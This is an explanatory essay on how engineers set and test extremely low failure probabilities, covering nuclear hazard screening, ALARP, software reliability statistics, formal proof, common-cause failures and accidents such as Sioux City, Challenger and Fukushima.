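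But these objects account for only about an eighth of the total in the table. Nearly half comes from objects 25 to 50 metres wide, which would not end civilisation and might not destroy the plant. Half of the impacts within the 24-kilometre circle would be more than 17 kilometres from the plant. According to the paper, new plants can probably withstand winds above 100 miles per hour. If a better estimate halved the damage radius, the area would shrink to a quarter and this size range's contribution would fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

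Fiely and colleagues also give a scaled-down version of the NRC's second test, under which designers can leave out a hazard if it is rarer than 10⁻⁷ a year and would damage the core less than one time in ten. The combined frequency of all the meteorites in the table is already below that limit, so designers can leave them out if the plant would survive more than nine in ten of them. That depends largely on how well the plant withstands wind and loss of grid power, which designers would want to know anyway.

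The solar storm calculation assumes that storms larger than any on record would disable the plant's instruments and controls as well as grid power, yet it uses the same one-in-a-million chance of core damage. If that chance were one in 10,000, these storms' contribution to the core damage frequency would rise from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ a year. Finding out how the reactor behaves without its controls would therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of how often such storms occur.

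*The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, 2022) describes a trial analysis of earthquakes for an advanced reactor. It found that detailed work can show which equipment matters and how strong it needs to be, but that uncertainty about the rarest earthquakes dominated the results. As an event becomes more severe, the chance that the plant fails approaches one, so the accident frequency approaches the frequency of the event itself, which is poorly known.

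For earthquakes, the NRC lets designers of new reactors show that a plant has a margin beyond its design level. They must have 95 percent confidence that, at 1.67 times the design shaking, the chance of failure is at most 5 percent. They don't need to know whether such an earthquake comes once in a million years or once in ten million. A similar test for wind could deal with mid-sized meteorites more usefully than arguing over the second digit of an estimate like 6.15 × 10⁻⁸.

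### Practical elimination

Engineers screen hazards by taking a cause, such as a meteorite, and deciding whether it needs further analysis. International guidance on the worst accidents starts from the outcome instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published this guidance in 2024 as *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination in the Design* (SSG-88). IAEA guides are not legally binding, but many countries base their rules on them.

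Designers must "practically eliminate" any sequence of events whose consequences they can't reasonably limit, if it could cause a large release of radioactive material or a release too early for people nearby to take protective action. Examples include a rupture of the reactor vessel, a hydrogen explosion that breaks the containment, and severe damage to spent fuel in its storage pool. Designers still have to study these sequences closely. The IAEA warns them not to overlook any because of "their low likelihood of occurrence".

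The preferred way to eliminate a sequence is to make it physically impossible. Designers have to show that the laws of nature rule it out, without relying on a pump, a valve that has to move, or human action. This works in only a few cases. In the rest, they must show with high confidence that the sequence is extremely unlikely.

Nuclear engineers need more than a low calculated probability to leave a hazard out. They first need engineering evidence, such as independent protective equipment with adequate margins, and use probabilities to support it. If one broken component could cause the disaster, as with the reactor vessel, the evidence is the quality of the component's design, manufacture and inspection over its whole life. Even a plant with a very low core damage frequency must have protection for its containment in case the core melts.

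When designers do use probabilities, they have to add up the probabilities of all the accident sequences and compare the total with the target for large or early releases, if there is one. As with hazards dropped in screening, sequences that each look negligible can together exceed the target.

Screening can still be legitimate. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a separate IAEA document that lets analysts drop a hazard if it adds less than a chosen percentage to the risk from internal events. But the two approaches conflict, because an omitted external hazard may cause the kind of release that designers were supposed to eliminate. Analysts could resolve much of this conflict by including rough estimates for the omitted hazards in the total risk, as US analysts do with fires.

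### Cheap improvements below the limit

British safety law adds a duty with no fixed probability cutoff. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. An employer may refuse an improvement only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine.

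British regulators use limits alongside this duty. The Health and Safety Executive generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to show that further reductions would cost too much. Below one in a million, regulators ask for less proof, but the operator must still make any improvement that is obviously worthwhile.

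Suppose a flood door would cut the frequency of a serious nuclear accident by 10⁻⁷ a year for 60 years, and the accident would cost £100 billion. The expected saving is

10⁻⁷ × 60 × £100 billion = £600,000

An operator who could fit the door for £200,000 should do so, however safe the plant already is. The operator could reasonably refuse to build a £60 million sea wall with the same effect, because it would cost a hundred times the saving. Under the normal US cut-off of 10⁻⁶ a year, analysts might have excluded the flood before anyone considered the door.

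Operators still need screening under ALARP, because they can't search an endless list of hazards for cheap improvements. But before dropping a hazard, an analyst should consider how easily the risk could be reduced. A flood at 10⁻⁷ a year deserves a closer look if a door would stop it, while a giant meteorite at a higher frequency may not. The US Bureau of Reclamation takes a similar approach to dams. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the bureau considers the case for reducing a risk, or studying it further, to be weaker below a failure frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year together with an expected 0.001 deaths a year. The bureau adds that these are not hard limits.

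### What the 2026 US rules changed

The NRC has since added a separate set of licensing rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can choose it instead of the older Parts 50 and 52. The NRC (2026) counted 915 comments on the draft published in October 2024.

Part 53 gives applicants more say over how to measure risk. It sets a radiation dose limit of 25 rem for a defined group of design-basis accidents, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. For other events, applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics". Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings* explains that applicants propose both these metrics and the associated performance objectives. Their risk assessments must still cover external hazards.

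Earlier drafts were more specific. A version that Grabaskas and colleagues described in 2022 required plants to meet the NRC's health objectives. Under these objectives, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of fatal cancer. The NRC changed its proposal on the health objectives before publishing the final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

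The freedom to choose a measure matters for advanced reactors because core damage frequency suits designs with solid fuel under water but, as Grabaskas and colleagues point out, has limited use for others. A developer who adopts another measure will need to justify a new cut-off rather than carry over one of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸ core damage accidents a year.

The older tests remained in use for conventional reactors after Part 53 took effect. In May 2026, EPRI still listed 10⁻⁶ a year as the normal cut-off and noted that newer designs might need a different one. Two months later, Fiely and colleagues asked the NRC and the industry to work out a cut-off for those designs.

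## Can anyone show that a failure is this rare?

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year is useful only if someone can tell whether a design or hazard falls below it. For the smallest probabilities, running the system and counting failures would take longer than recorded history, so engineers rely on calculation, experience and proof. They then have to ask how likely those are to be mistaken.

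### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a system runs for t hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of this is exp(−λt). That chance is 5 percent when λt = −ln 0.05, or about 3, which gives

λ = 3/t

A system with a failure rate above 3/t would have less than a 5 percent chance of running for t hours without a failure, so after such a test statisticians claim 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/t. This is not the same as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/t, which also depends on what they believed before the test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. At 99 percent confidence it takes 4.6 × 10⁹ hours. If the system fails once during the test, 95 percent confidence takes 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

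| Claimed failure rate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for one unit | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (airliner limit for a major failure condition) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A manufacturer could test for the first limit, but testing for the last would take too long. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to log enough hours, and all the aircraft would be retired before then.

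For equipment that acts only when needed, testers count demands instead of hours. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 failure-free demands, which support a failure probability below one in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence. Running that many tests is feasible. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Extensive testing after the reactor got its licence supported the weaker figure.

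For driverless cars, exposure is measured in miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the 3/t rule, a company's cars would have to drive between 210 and 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they do better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). So a company could feasibly test whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Some developers aim to be a hundred or a thousand times safer, and showing a hundredfold improvement would take more than 20 billion miles with the same software throughout.

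### Extrapolating from fixed faults

Programmers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so it might be possible to predict the final failure rate from how fast a program improves. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this at NASA with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

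A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second must have a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to keep its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion. Extending the line suggests that the program would reach this level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates all assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

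Programs that receive few inputs are easier to test than a flight-control computer, which receives many. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that needs an input only once a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

Rare failures are hard to rule out partly because the faults that remain after a long test are the ones that seldom cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail every five years on average, and fixing one would reduce the failure rate by a tenth of a percent. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

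### Writing the program three times

Two unreliable channels can make a reliable pair, so some designers have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and the vote goes wrong if two fail on the same run. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second.

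Butler and Finelli point out that if separately written programs don't fail independently, the rate at which they fail together could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Two teams may misread the same sentence of the specification or mishandle the same hard case. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts.

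Testing can expose this problem in poor programs but can't rule it out in good ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, but suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

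### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a period without failures reveals about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and adjusts them to fit the evidence. Suppose that at first the observer considers every rate equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, each rate λ gets a weight proportional to exp(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced such a record. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

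P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion.

This starting point is too pessimistic, as the two researchers admit, because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as just as likely as one between zero and one. So they also considered an observer with grounds for optimism, who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46 percent, and the test adds only four points.

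Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but the longer the test, the more its result depended on how realistic the simulation was and how reliably the software marked each answer right or wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

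They also clarified that they had never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone could credibly claim for software. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting one, often at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They considered it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor and to a national air traffic control system.

### Why hardware has a rate and software has a level

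Engineers don't test a pair of hydraulic pumps for 340,000 years either. They test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. In the two-channel aircraft, each channel could fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that engineers could demonstrate by running a hundred units for about four months. They get the figure of 10⁻¹⁰ for losing both by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. This assumes that the channels fail independently, which is plausible for worn bearings and dead capacitors if the channels have separate power supplies and separate boxes. Mechanical engineers can also make a part stronger than it needs to be, for example by using a cable that holds ten tonnes for a five-tonne load.

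Software offers little such evidence. A line of code has no failure rate that carries over from one program to the next, and a program that handles an input of 10,000 correctly may fail on 4,127. Software doesn't wear out, and a program given the same input in the same state will do the same thing every time, so some engineers argue that its reliability can only meaningfully be one or zero. Bishop and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause a failure or when they will arrive, and that the probability describes this uncertainty.

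Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the usual formulas also assume the same chance of failure on every run. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/t rule would have supported a failure rate below one in 10,000 per hour, but the program would have failed the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each before then would not have revealed the fault either.

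This shows that test conditions have to represent the conditions of use, including the calendar. It also weakens the case for long tests, which was already weak because they would take 340,000 years even under the most favourable assumptions. It doesn't show that probability has no place in software.

Aviation regulators assign software a level of development rigour instead of a failure rate. The industry guidelines DO-178C (2011) offer no method of predicting such a rate, because the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". In a critical summary of an earlier edition's position, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Under British nuclear guidance of the time, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical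 software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add a separate system, as at Sizewell B.

### Decades of safe flying

The best evidence for the aviation approach is that it seems to have worked. Daniels and Tudor point out that in nearly 30 years of service, no passenger jet has been lost because software developed under these guidelines failed to meet its requirements. If jets with such software flew an average of 50 million hours a year, which is a rough guess, they accumulated 1.5 billion hours. The 3/t rule then gives a rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ such losses per hour from all the software on board together, which is far lower than anyone could have shown in 1993.

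These hours are less helpful to someone certifying a new airliner, because they belong to many different programs and a new program starts with none. Experience with the development method carries over to some extent, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it proves little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, which is large by the standards of aviation.

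The record also leaves out errors in the requirements. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are now the weakest part of the process, and they are probably right. But the limit of 10⁻⁹ is supposed to protect passengers from errors in the requirements as well as errors in implementing them.

### Using what people already believe

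If testing alone can't support a claim, the claim has to depend heavily on prior evidence. But Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete set of beliefs, with a weight for every possible failure rate, and few engineers can supply one. When a test shows no failures, a weight that somebody chose for mathematical convenience may determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a way round this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a belief that evidence can support, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

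For a test without failures, the worst case is simple. Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and p the higher rate that the engineer hopes to rule out. The worst case puts all of θ at exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

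C = θ exp(−εt) / [θ exp(−εt) + (1 − θ) exp(−pt)]

If the designers of an airliner system start out 90 percent confident that its probability of failure is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, they would need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident that it is at most 10⁻⁹. That is less than a third of the 3 × 10⁹ hours needed without the initial confidence, but still 95,000 years for one unit. The reduction matters more for a driverless car. If its makers start out 90 percent confident that it has a tenth of the human fatal crash rate, 75 million miles without a fatal crash would make them 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. They would have to justify the initial 90 percent, perhaps with evidence from simulations and from a separate safety system that can stop the car.

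*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) addresses changing conditions with the example of a car that has driven safely through a winter and is about to start driving in summer. The assessors are 80 percent confident that it fails in at most one traffic situation in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous for it than winter. They want to show that it fails in at most one situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, their confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

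Some logs record that a driverless car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a child. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that assessors who try to use such data conservatively may still end up dangerously optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) also show that the beliefs that are most pessimistic about the chance that software will handle its next m demands differ from those that are most pessimistic about its failure rate. They add that small departures from independence between one demand and the next can change the results significantly.

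### Proving that a fault is absent

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of. In formal verification, programmers write down precisely what a program must do, or must never do, and then prove that the code complies, usually with software that checks each step.

Proof can support a different kind of claim from testing, namely that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If engineers are 99 percent sure that it has none, the chance that it ever causes a dangerous failure is at most 1 percent, however many aircraft use it. A program that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has the same 1 percent chance of failing over ten million flight hours, but a 63 percent chance over a billion. Bishop and colleagues also think that experts are more comfortable judging whether a simple, carefully checked program is perfect than whether a flawed one fails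 less than once in a billion hours.

Daniels and Tudor argue that faster processors have made automated proof practical and cost-effective. They say a Microsoft tool that uses automated proof to check Windows device drivers has greatly reduced system crashes.

Daniels and Tudor also describe a trial with car software in which researchers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48, but the tool that used formal methods also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and it took 60 to 80 percent less time. (Tudor's company makes that tool.)

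A proof can show only that software meets the requirements someone wrote down. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because the software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until sensors registered weight on both main wheels. The requirements specified that behavior, so a proof would have confirmed that the software was correct. Proofs about code also assume that the processor works, and about one in a thousand may be defective. Proving that code is free of memory errors is also far from proving that it is safe. Proof can remove whole classes of fault from the analysis, but the 99 percent in the example above has to cover the specification and everything else the proof assumes.

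### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote this assumption into the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster, and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". An analyst's report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that in those cases the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

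10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The overall probability is a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

| Calculated probability | Chance that the analysis is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
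| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Correcting for possible mistakes in the analysis hardly matters when the calculated probability is one in 1,000, but it matters more than the calculation itself when that probability is very small. A designer who adds a third backup and lowers the calculated probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² has made the system almost no safer unless the backup also protects against those mistakes.

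Software researchers reached a similar result from another direction. Suppose an expert is confident, with a doubt of x, that a system's chance of failing on demand is no more than y. Bishop and colleagues ask what failure probability the expert could safely enter into a larger calculation. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right, and always fails if the expert is wrong, which gives

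y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This is a severe version of the formula of Ord and colleagues, with the chance of disaster under a flawed analysis set to one. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, an expert needs to be 99.91 percent sure that it is no higher than one in 10,000. To claim 10⁻⁹ this way, the expert would need to put the chance of being wrong below one in a billion, and few people can be that sure of anything they have worked out themselves.

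### Are the extra numbers only guesses?

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular analysis is flawed, but Ord and colleagues offer some rough comparisons. Journals formally retract about six biomedical papers in 100,000, but the rate might be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations in hospitals involve a wrong dose, even though the staff know that a mistake can kill. These figures come from outside engineering, and a flaw that would matter in a medical paper might not affect an aircraft's safety. Still, they suggest that one in a billion is implausibly low as an error rate for any long argument.

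The conclusion doesn't require exact guesses. A calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ can stand only if the product of the last two inputs is well below 10⁻⁹, so anyone who relies on the calculation is also making a much bolder guess, that the product is that small.

One of their cases comes from particle physics. Before an American collider opened in 2000, physicists put the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. Even if only one such mistake in a million concealed a real disaster, that would add 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk, more than the original bound. Five years after the collider opened, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers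 would find that their planet had survived, however common such disasters were. The corrected bound was lower, at 10⁻¹² a year, so this flaw had not hidden any extra danger.

That result fits the objection that a mistake can just as easily make a risk look too large. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but when the calculated figure is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. The chance of disaster if the argument is wrong is harder to defend. A bad proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge dangerous, so the right figure is what a sensible person would have believed without the analysis. That is practically nothing for dropping a pencil, but may be quite high for an untried flight-control system.

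For engineers, experience limits that input. If a hidden flaw makes a system fail at a rate r, the chance that it stays hidden for n hours is exp(−rn). The danger it adds to the next hour is then r exp(−rn), which is never more than about 0.37/n, because worse flaws would probably have shown themselves already. Treating each hour as one demand, the bound of Bishop and colleagues falls from x + y − xy to roughly

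y + 0.37x/n

If the expert is 99.9 percent sure beforehand of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a million failure-free hours bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. This takes far less testing than the 3 × 10⁹ hours mentioned earlier, but it depends on the expert's prior confidence. It also works only for flaws that had a fair chance to appear in those million hours, so it would miss the leap-year fault. A repository that has to last 10,000 years can't build up such a record before people depend on it.

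A second line of argument can also reduce the doubt. If two analyses each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both are wrong one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are wrong is one in 1,000, the second term drops to 10⁻⁹ and the total to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. Their second argument was that any black holes that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge and so be no more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays. Their third was that even if the first two arguments failed, the survival of dense stars ruled out a quick end to the Earth.

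Independence is as hard to show for arguments as for pumps and programs. Two teams may use the same accident data or textbook. If one flaw in twenty is common to both analyses, both are wrong about once in 20,000 cases, and the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 50 times the calculated figure. A second team that repeats the same method will catch arithmetic errors but not a hazard that the method leaves out. At Sizewell B, the second line was a simpler machine built with different technology, which would still be there if the argument about the software was wrong.

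## Why do failures judged extremely unlikely still happen?

When a failure judged nearly impossible happens, investigators usually find a mistake that more careful arithmetic would not have caught. Engineers may have overlooked a single cause that could make several parts fail, used a bad figure in a sound calculation, or misjudged how much harm a failure would do. Sometimes they made no mistake, and the failure was one that a probability limit above zero allows.

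### One cause, several failures

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced at the US company General Atomic in 1975. The factor β is the fraction of a channel's failures that disable all the other channels too. If each of two channels fails with probability Q when needed, the chance that both fail is about

P ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

The squared term is the probability that both channels fail separately on the same occasion, and βQ is the probability that a single cause disables both. For the two pumps that each fail one time in 1,000 and share one failure in twenty, β is 0.05, the squared term is 9 × 10⁻⁷ and βQ is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

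| Channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A second channel makes this system about 20 times more reliable, but a third adds almost nothing. The model understates the third channel's benefit, because some causes disable two channels but not all three. A checklist in IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on how far apart the channels are and how much they differ.

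The two-channel aircraft needs a much smaller β. Each channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so a β of 5 percent would put the loss of both at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the limit. To stay below 10⁻⁹, the channels can share at most about one failure in 11,000. To be 95 percent confident of that under the 3/t rule, the airline would have to examine about 33,000 channel failures without finding a shared one. At 20 failures a year, that would take more than 1,600 years.

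A single cause can disable every backup in a careful design, as happened on United Airlines Flight 232. The DC-10 airliner needs hydraulic pressure to move its flight controls, so McDonnell Douglas gave it three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid. On 19 July 1989, a large rotating disk in the tail engine burst. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, debris cut the lines of two systems, and the third failed because the burst damaged its parts on the engine. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

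Three hydraulic pumps wear out more or less independently, but on the airliner that crashed at Sioux City, the lines of all three hydraulic systems ran through the tail, where debris from one engine could cut them all. The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had considered a total hydraulic failure so unlikely that the pilots had no procedure for it. In effect, they had treated its probability as zero. They had done so despite a recent warning in 1985, when a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems after a pressure bulkhead near the tail burst. After the Sioux City crash, McDonnell Douglas added a valve that keeps fluid in one system if debris cuts its lines in the tail.

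The disk burst because a flaw in its titanium had grown into a fatigue crack. Mechanics had inspected the disk 760 flights earlier, and the NTSB concluded that they could have found the crack then.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

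Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. Many of the joint failures came from awkward special cases in the geometry that different programmers had got wrong in different ways.

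The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. A typical version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If three versions chosen at random had voted, at least two would have failed together on an average of about 37 inputs, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Three versions would therefore have been usefully more reliable than one, by a factor of about 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have claimed a factor of more than 600.

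The experiment used a single small problem, solved by students, so it can't supply a β for other programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem. Advocates of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them and complains of inaccurate statements about the work.

Cost used to be the other objection to writing a program several times, but language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

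### Estimates that were too low

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about one in 100, and managers said one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

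NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of one in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated failure rate and 39 percent at the engineers'. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 560 to one in 19. But even one in 560 is nearly 180 times the managers' estimate.

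NASA's managers had no good evidence for their estimate of the shuttle's chance of failure. The shuttle used two large solid-fuel boosters, and 121 of about 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or one in 24. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was necessarily very close to one. Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to one or ought to be.

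Evidence from earlier shuttle flights also suggested that failure was more likely than officials had judged. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, although the designers never intended the seals to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. A failed seal then destroyed Challenger. A later NASA study estimated that the risk of losing a shuttle was around one in ten on each of the earliest flights. If that is right, NASA had about an 8 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

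The error was in NASA's risk estimate, which seems to have been based on how safe the shuttle needed to be. NASA had no numerical acceptance limit for the shuttle, and it had not used a cut-off to drop the seals from its analysis.

TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, underestimated how high a tsunami could reach there. When it planned the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the water level at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. It raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the water reached about 14 to 15 metres at the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactor cores melted.

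TEPCO had already calculated a wave of about that height. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, and put the chance of one on any given stretch at about 6 percent in 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and got a wave height of 15.7 metres. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

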